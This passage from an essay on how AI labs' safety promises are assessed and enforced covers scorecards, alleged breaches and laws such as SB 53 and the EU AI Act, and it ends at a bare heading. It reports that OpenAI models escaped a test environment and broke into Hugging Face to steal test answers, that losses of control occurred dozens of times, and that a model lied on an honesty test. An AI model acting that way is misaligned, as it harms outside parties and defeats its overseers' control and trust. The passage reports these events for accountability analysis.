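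Red teaming shows the difference. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks because it had tested o1 for every kind of risk in the pledge and reported doing so. SaferAI checked whether the frameworks promised open-ended red teaming, in which testers search for dangers that nobody has listed yet, and no company scored above 10%. Both scores are fair, because OpenAI had kept its promise to look for known dangers but had made no comparable promise to look for unknown ones.

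SaferAI also scored only frameworks, so OpenAI got no credit for things it did but hadn't committed to in its framework. SaferAI chose this approach because a system card reports what a company did once, while a framework commits the company to keep doing it. It also thought that counting every publication would favour large companies. The choice explains why Meta scored a point ahead of Google DeepMind. Meta made more explicit promises about modelling threats, while Google DeepMind's framework relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Assessments that count research and system cards put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

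How a score sounds also depends on the scale. The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its own section on frameworks but left the grading to its reviewers, who gave OpenAI a C+. That grade and SaferAI's 33% both mean that the framework is better than most but has large gaps, although a C+ sounds like a pass and 33% like a bad failure. SaferAI calls its standard aspirational, and no company reached 50% in any of its four areas. Its scores are therefore more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether one has passed.

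### Sending a report to see what happens

All three assessments rely mainly on documents, but outsiders can test some promises directly. In February 2024 a researcher checked whether AI companies had working channels for reporting security flaws and problems with models, as they had promised the British and US governments. The researcher read the companies' instructions and then sent in test reports.

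Most companies did badly, though Google and the chipmaker NVIDIA got perfect scores. Listing an email address and answering messages would have put a company in the top five. Companies handled ordinary security flaws much better than problems such as jailbreaks, probably because they had more practice with them. The researcher could find a press contact for every company within minutes, so the poor results had little to do with technical difficulty.

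Wang and colleagues later gave NVIDIA no points for reports from outsiders. They were scoring the same promise to the US government, to reward people for reporting weaknesses or include AI systems in an existing bug bounty. They looked for published evidence of such a programme and found none, whereas the researcher had tested whether a report got through. Someone who had found a dangerous flaw in an NVIDIA model would probably have cared more about the researcher's result. A company can also have a well-described bounty programme and an inbox that nobody reads, so it's worth sending a test message.

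The 2024 results are far too old to describe these companies now, but the method takes few resources and anyone could repeat it. It works for any promise that involves responding to the public, but not for promises about what happens inside the lab, which include most of the important ones. A tester should tell the company afterwards that the report was a test, since staff who deal with real flaws have spent time on it.

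### What assessors do about secrecy

When a promise concerned what happens inside a lab, the assessors had to decide how to score a company that published nothing about it. For the security of model weights, Wang and colleagues gave such companies zero. The Future of Life Institute left the subject out because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. SaferAI graded what each company's framework promised.

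Each choice has a drawback. A zero gives a lab that privately keeps its promise the same score as one that ignores it. Leaving the subject out means a lab with terrible security loses no points. Grading the promise rewards a lab that writes a good promise but does little to keep it. SaferAI admits it may overrate such labs and underrate careful ones that publish less.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, but argue that companies which promised something in public should be ready to show the public what they did. They also point out that at least one company met each indicator on model weights, so some disclosure must be possible without giving secrets away. This is a good argument for disclosing that a safeguard exists, because a thief learns almost nothing from hearing that a lab has an insider threat programme, but a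 weaker one for disclosing the details that would show whether the programme works.

An assessor could reduce the problem by using three labels instead of two: evidence that the lab kept the promise, evidence that it broke it, and not enough evidence either way. OpenAI would then have 25 promises kept, none shown to be broken, and five unknown. This is more accurate than calling it 83% compliant, though harder to fit in a headline. A lab could also see from its unknowns what it should publish next.

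Assessors can also make the opposite mistake and believe a lab that is wrong about itself. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. When it ranked Anthropic first in July 2026, Anthropic hadn't yet disclosed the eleven-month gap in its bioweapons filters, so nobody scoring public documents could have known about it.

### Whose weights, and whose worries

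A total score depends on how its parts are weighted, and nobody has a neutral way to choose the weights. Wang and colleagues weighted their 30 indicators equally, which put NVIDIA ahead of Palantir by 50% to 47%. If they had weighted the eight commitments equally instead, Palantir would lead by 44% to 42%. SaferAI weighted its four areas equally. If governance were left out, OpenAI would beat Anthropic by about 33% to 29%. An assessor should therefore publish the scores for each part as well as the total, as all three assessors did, and check whether different weights would change the ranking.

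The choice of areas matters most to a company's score in the AI Safety Index. The reviewers gave every company poor grades for existential safety, which covers its plans for AI that could match or exceed people. That area counts for a sixth of the total, and without it Anthropic's score would be about 2.9, a B-. The institute includes it because official guidelines don't explicitly address it and many leading researchers think it urgent. Someone who thinks such AI is far off would reasonably leave the area out, but the companies in the index can't easily make that argument, since several of them say they are building such AI.

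Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its worries. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode. Nathan Calvin, also of Encode, later published nine complaints about Anthropic. The panel still put Anthropic first, so the reviewers' worries probably did more to lower all the labs' grades than to change their ranking. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but admits that their backgrounds affect their judgements.

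Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. This is partly right. One indicator is whether a company prevents users from training away a model's safeguards, and no company can do that once people have the weights. But releasing open models doesn't prevent Mistral from publishing the safety framework it promised in Seoul, and Thinking Machines Lab tested its open models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

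The assessors hope that scores will make companies behave better. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. This is hard to verify, and the institute has an incentive to believe it. SaferAI warns that public scores might also encourage companies to make strong promises mainly to improve their reputation. An assessor can guard against this by using the procedure above to check the new promises a year later.

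Labs could make it easier for outsiders to check them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a company publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what it has done about each part. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments beside the actions it took on them. The page gives outsiders a specific claim to check for each commitment, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its promises. A lab could set up a similar page on the day it publishes new principles, leaving the actions blank until it takes them.

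## Cases in which labs were accused of breaking a promise

When critics accuse a lab of breaking a particular promise, the lab often has to explain how it interprets that promise. Outsiders can't learn this from a scorecard, which averages over dozens of promises. To judge the accusation, they need to know what the lab promised, what it did, who noticed and how, how the lab responded, and what happened next.

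### OpenAI's 20% for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power. The promise was unusually definite for one about research, because it specified an amount, a starting date and a period.

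*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to about six people familiar with the team's work, the team never got close to that amount. OpenAI gave the team a much smaller share of its regular budget, which it reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely turned down requests for extra chips. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

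Outsiders couldn't have noticed this, because they can't see how a lab divides its computing power. The story came out after Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, whose exit agreements let it take back shares from former employees who criticised it. They all said the team never got its 20%. Five said the problem got worse after the board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023, while one said it had affected the team from the start.

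OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. The reply that Kahn quotes doesn't mention the 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs in the company.

OpenAI could have defended itself by pointing out how unclear its sentence was. It never told the team how to count the 20%, and one source listed three possibilities:

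- 20% in each of the four years
- 5% in each year, which adds up to 20%
- 1% or 2% in each of the first three years, and the rest in the fourth

A team that got 1–2% a year would be far behind on either of the first two readings. If OpenAI had meant to save most of the computing power for the last year, the team would have been on schedule, with 14% to 17% still to come by July 2027. OpenAI has bought so much computing power since 2023 that it could probably still keep the literal promise, by giving its safety researchers a fifth of what it had in 2023 and publishing the figure. But it is fair to call the promise broken, because hardly anyone who read it in 2023 would have expected OpenAI to disband the team within a year and leave nearly everything to the end. There would be much less dispute if OpenAI had promised a minimum for each year and a yearly report.

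### Google's late model card

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and the other signers promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government safety institutes, had taken part in the testing. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which anyone could use for free. Google advertised it as leading common benchmarks by "meaningful margins" but published no model card, Google's name for a system card.

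A missing document is easy to notice. According to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the company had not published a model card because it considered the model "experimental". Six days later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had apparently broken promises it made at the Seoul summit and to the US government. Google published a short model card in mid-April and a fuller one on 28 April.

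PauseAI's British members emailed their MPs, and in August 60 parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the pledge (Fortune, 2025). The signers wanted a specific timeline for publishing safety evaluations of future models. One of them, the former defence secretary Des Browne, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. Google also said that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it, so the institute's checks could not have affected the decision to release the model.

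Google was late, but it's harder to show that it broke its promise to "publicly report", because the promise set no deadline. Calling the model experimental was a poor excuse, since the label doesn't make a model less dangerous when anyone can use it. The signers of the Seoul pledge could have avoided the dispute by promising to publish the report on or before the day people outside the company get access.

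The letter had no legal force. Google was soon in a similar dispute, which Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

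When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model. This inference is plausible but not certain, because such a mode can also raise a model's score by running it for longer. If Gallagher is right, people used a new frontier model for seven days before its model card appeared, compared with about three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

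### xAI's honesty limit

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The limit was unusually clear, so the Midas Project could identify the breach by comparing the two numbers.

xAI answered that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. As Gallagher points out, dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a coding agent, which acts on a computer, than in a chatbot that only talks. And if xAI thought coding models were different, it could have written that exception a week earlier. This is about as clear as a breach gets.

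xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. The model may really have been more honest than Grok Code Fast 1, or xAI may have trained it until it passed. Nobody can tell from the score alone, and a company that measures its own models against its own limit has a reason to stop improving as soon as they pass. The limit was also very lenient, since it would let xAI release a model that lied in nearly half of the test.

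### GPT-5.3-Codex and three disputed words

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises extra safeguards for models with High hacking ability. Some of these safeguards are against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its makers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It wrote in the system card that this was the first launch it was treating as High for cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". Fortune (2026) lists these safeguards as safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to the most advanced abilities, and enforcement against misuse.

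Within a week, the Midas Project compared the card with the framework and concluded that the safeguards against misalignment were missing. It alleged that OpenAI had therefore broken California's new law, which requires labs to follow the frameworks they publish. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

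In its defence, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the card, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in testing, and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed.

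Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler also rejected OpenAI's reading. The Midas Project argued that it was hard to be sure the new model lacked long-range autonomy, because OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

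The last point is the strongest, because OpenAI explained the sentence in the card for the same model that would benefit from the less strict reading. A company can honestly discover that it worded a sentence badly, but even if this was only a clarification, it favoured OpenAI.

OpenAI also handled two similar doubts in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold for hacking, but it applied the safeguards for that level anyway. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but it relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement and didn't apply the extra safeguards. It's hard to see why doubt was a good enough reason for more protection in the first case but not the second.

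The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and the question of what the framework required remains open. The question became more pressing in July, when newer OpenAI models reportedly worked on their own for days while attacking another company. Even on OpenAI's own reading of the framework, the extra safeguards should therefore have been in place for those models, though the attack doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same.

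### OpenAI's promise to halt

In the same framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. A model can reach the Critical level for hacking by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or by inventing and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and reached the internet through an unknown flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts argue this looked like Critical ability. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed that, and whether it would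 have the required safeguards in place before continuing.

OpenAI didn't answer directly, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models had crossed the threshold on a plain reading, but he conceded that the text was open to dispute. The threshold mentions flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind, which give an attacker deep control over a computer's operating system.

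Two weeks later OpenAI applied the promise to a different model, Astra. When it announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all use, and tightened its test environments (Li, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*). *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the company delayed Astra's wider release. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, set out the stronger safeguards it required, and released the model that month.

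On the evidence available, OpenAI kept its promise for Astra and acted somewhat earlier than it had to, although outsiders had to rely on its account of which work had stopped. It paused only some of the work, and the framework says "halt", but in August OpenAI only suspected that Astra was Critical, so the framework didn't yet require a halt. By the time the company confirmed the rating, it had described safeguards for that level. OpenAI's answer to Nolan didn't settle the separate question of whether it should already have halted work on the models that attacked Hugging Face.

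Keeping the promise put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because it held back its best model for weeks while competitors carried on. Li describes the pause as one of the first times a developer publicly held back a model over security concerns. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI also delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI deserves credit for that decision too, but the statement doesn't identify the bar, so outsiders can't tell whether a written rule required the delay.

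OpenAI still faced consequences for the July attack. On 4 August, 15 states, some of them Republican-led, wrote to the company to complain that it had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" test environment was in fact secure or isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the signers.

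California opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued OpenAI in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) summarises the charges as deceptive safety claims and the development of models that could put the public at risk.

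The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on OpenAI's public assurances that it tested experimental models in secure environments and monitored them closely. The state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it, and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

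### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's law. In it, the company commits to rating each new model from tier one to tier three on each of four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards.

The Midas Project then looked for the tiers in OpenAI's system cards and found none, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Tiers for all four risks were missing for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, twelve tiers in total.

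OpenAI said it was "confident" that it was complying with the law. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document showed how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This answers part of the complaint, because the cards do assess hacking and biological weapons under the Preparedness Framework. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, a danger that the attack on Hugging Face had just illustrated.

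If OpenAI had assigned the tiers internally, it could have ended most of the argument by publishing twelve numbers. It gave a general answer instead, so it is reasonable to suspect that it hadn't assigned them. A company that publishes two frameworks should at least state in each system card how results under one translate into the other.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Verdict | What the lab could argue | How outsiders found out | Known consequence |
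|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | Broken on any natural reading | Most of it could come in the fourth year | Staff and former staff talked | Public criticism |
| Google's model card | Late | The release was "experimental", and the pledge set no deadline | The card was missing | A letter from 60 parliamentarians |
| xAI's honesty limit | Clear breach | The limit didn't cover coding models | A score was above the limit | None beyond criticism |
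| GPT-5.3-Codex | Unresolved, because of ambiguous wording | The rule also required long-range autonomy | The card didn't match the framework | None; the attorney general wouldn't comment |
| OpenAI's promise to halt | Kept for Astra; disputed for the July models | The July attack may not meet the definition | OpenAI announced the pause; Hugging Face detected the attack | Investigations and a lawsuit over the attack |
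| OpenAI's risk tiers | Apparently a clear breach | Tests under another framework were enough | The tiers were missing | None beyond criticism |

The clearest breaches concern things that outsiders can check, such as a test score or a tier on a page. OpenAI's promise of computing power also included a number, but only insiders could see whether the company was keeping it. A lab that makes a definite promise about something outsiders can't see therefore also needs to promise to publish the evidence.

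Ambiguity helped OpenAI in the GPT-5.3-Codex case because it both wrote the rule and decided what the rule meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, and readers of safety frameworks could sensibly do the same. Labs would then have a reason to look for unclear sentences before a launch.

A lab can also avoid a breach by deciding that its model lacks the ability that would trigger a promise. Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes, acknowledges that Anthropic's old policy created pressure to do this, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. Outsiders would find such a decision much harder to detect than a missing model card, so labs may have broken promises this way without anyone noticing.

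Very vague promises rarely lead to a clear breach. A year after the White House commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for instance, excluded jailbreaks from their bug bounty programmes. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed labs' safety work, thought that even these programmes arguably complied. OpenAI reportedly rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a single week and planned the launch party before it knew the results, but it could still say that it had tested the model.

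Counting accusations is a poor way to rank labs. OpenAI appears in four of the six cases, partly because it releases models often and publishes a lot that critics can compare. Mistral can't break a frontier safety framework because it doesn't have one.

Critics caught most of these labs quickly, within a week in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, but a lab that breaks a promise without hurting anyone has so far risked little more than embarrassment. Under California's law a violation can cost up to $1 million, so the three releases without risk tiers might cost OpenAI $3 million if the state pursued them and won. That is far too little to change when a company of OpenAI's size launches a model. Only the attack on Hugging Face, which had a victim outside the company, led to a lawsuit.

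Kept promises attract less attention, particularly when they require little sacrifice. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators without waiting for other labs to do the same. Anthropic has kept this promise so far, but the promise is only a few months old, and letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model.

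Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. But no promise required Anthropic's six-week training delay, so the delay can't show whether the company keeps promises that go against its interests. OpenAI's pause on Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI had written years earlier what it would do about such a model.

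## When published principles have legal force

Labs accused of breaking a promise have mostly risked bad press, because the promise was voluntary. In January 2026, a California law took effect that requires the largest labs to follow their own safety frameworks. State laws like this one make a lab's own wording binding. A published text can also gain legal force through the European Union's AI Act, consumer-protection law against deceptive claims, or securities law, which covers what a company tells investors. Under these laws, the text matters mostly as evidence that the lab managed a risk badly or misled somebody.

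| Law | Who it covers | What they must publish | What counts as a breach | Who can act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | A framework, any material changes, and a report with each new model | Not following the framework, not publishing, or misleading statements | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
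| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers, with the same revenue line for the main duties | A framework and other disclosures | Not adhering to the framework, among others | Attorney general and the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market | Under the code of practice, summaries where needed; regulators get the full documents | Not assessing and reducing serious risks | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
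| California's Unfair Competition Law | Any business | Nothing | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices | Attorney general, some local prosecutors, customers who lost money | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders and repayment |
| US securities law | Any company that sells securities | Listed companies must disclose important facts to investors | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission, investors | Fines, and damages that depend on investors' losses |

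### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts three duties on a large frontier developer that matter most for published principles:

- It must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks.
- If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification within 30 days".
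- It must not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about how it implements or complies with the framework.

The bill requires a lab to "comply with" its own published framework, which makes what the lab wrote enforceable. This requirement is easy to miss because the official summary at the top of the bill mentions only writing, implementing and publishing the framework. A lab has a defence if it made a false statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The defence doesn't cover failures to follow the framework, so a lab that honestly misread its own rule, as OpenAI's critics might say it did with GPT-5.3-Codex, could still have broken the law.

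The duty to justify changes is weaker, because a lab has to give a reason but nobody has to approve it, and the lab can publish it after the change. Anthropic would not have broken any rule when it narrowed its security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, because it published the new text with an explanation.

SB 53 also doesn't set a minimum for what a framework must promise. The lab has to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of internal use. It could arguably cover outside assessment by writing that it asks outsiders to assess its models whenever it thinks this would be useful. It would be almost impossible to show that the lab had broken that promise.

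SB 53 doesn't cover most broad principles. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model that nobody is supervising, or a model that escapes control. OpenAI's Charter and Google's AI principles aren't procedures for managing such incidents, so the state couldn't use SB 53 to make either company follow them.

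The revenue threshold leaves another gap. Safe Superintelligence does not plan to sell anything until its work is finished, so it could train an extremely capable model without having to publish a framework. If the model passed the computing threshold, the company would still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 is more definite about timing. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model, and can do so in a system card. Google's delay of about three weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably be illegal today. The law makes an exception for access that a lab gives outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate a model. Google could argue that an "experimental" release qualifies, but that would be hard to defend when anyone could use the model for free.

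Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Apart from incidents that involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe, it covers only cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also reveal a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test meant to provoke it. In the best-known AI incident of the year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but no one has reported that they hurt anyone or did $1 billion in damage. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident.

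Labs send the same office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. The public can't see these summaries. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers amended the bill to remove them from public disclosure and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an early version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act mainly requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework. California's law imposes a similar duty.

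The final version is milder than the first. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced a test based on computing power with California's revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Three violations could therefore cost a lab $7 million in New York, compared with $3 million in California.

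New York's more useful addition is a regulator. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists oversight among the main differences from California, along with incident response, penalties and disclosure of who owns the developer. The state's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's attorney general can sue over a bad framework only after a lab has violated the law. A regulator that writes rules might be able to clarify vague requirements beforehand, though how much this helps will depend on the rules.

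### Federal plans to override the states

Congress could override both state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

President Trump has wanted a single national AI standard since at least December 2025, when he told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in its way, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal state laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. Gallagher notes that its recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks. A House draft from June proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*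 (2026). In September, Senate negotiators also proposed overriding state laws, but their proposal would give companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

OpenAI proposed in June that Congress copy the main requirements of the state laws into federal law and then override the states. Khan (2026) goes through this proposal line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and warns that labs might be free of the state laws for several years before the federal system could function. Congress could override the states in a day, but OpenAI's plan relies on tests and outside assessors that don't exist yet. The plan would also make labs submit models to a government evaluator that couldn't stop a release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block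 or reverse a release.

Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that Congress hadn't passed a comprehensive bill by mid-November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported one. SB 53 therefore remains in force. California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to go further and slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

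### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

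These duties are general, so the Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to show companies how to meet them. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, put it into practice and give it to the EU's AI Office. It also agrees to give the office a report on each model before releasing it. Signers have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

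OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Mistral still had no published framework in July 2026. If it has a model above the threshold, European officials should have a framework from Mistral that outsiders have never seen.

Signing the code is voluntary, and breaking it isn't automatically illegal. But a company that signs can rely on the code to show that it meets the Act, so a signer that ignores its own framework loses its easiest defence. Meta, which didn't sign, has to meet the same duties in some other way. This design is sensible because a lab can't avoid its duties by promising nothing, as it largely can under an American law that enforces whatever the lab chose to write.

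Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine providers of these models. Models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For a lab with a turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine would be €600 million, which might affect a launch. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the market.

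### Deceptive claims to the public

Under consumer-protection law, a lab can be punished if its published safety principles deceive people, even though the law doesn't require it to publish any. American regulators have long applied this kind of law to privacy policies. Facebook settled federal charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement.

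California is trying something similar with AI safety. The title page of its November complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The deception claim depends on OpenAI's promises, because the state has to show that OpenAI misled people when it described its test environments as secure and closely monitored. The state can argue nuisance without relying on those promises, since a company can endanger the public without having promised anything.

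Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had told the public about only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control. No general rule requires a company to publish every failed test, so the difference doesn't prove deception. The omission would look much worse if OpenAI reassured customers about its monitoring while it knew of dozens of undisclosed cases.

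*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who replied that the state appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab had identified. OpenAI has also published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. A company can mislead its customers about a problem its competitors share, so the point about other labs is a poor answer to the deception claim, though it is a fair point about who deserves blame for a problem nobody has solved.

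The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted 80 incidents, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading message, and with a million such people the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a court to order changes in how the company operates, which could restrict OpenAI more than a fine would.

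A state can also demand documents that a watchdog would never get, but the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. PPC Land (2026) describes a complaint with ten counts, including deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General blames misrepresentations about ChatGPT for suicides and for addiction among minors, so the case is more about ChatGPT's effects on ordinary users than about frontier safety frameworks. Florida also named Altman as a defendant, which is relevant to any executive about to sign a statement of principles.

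### Statements to investors

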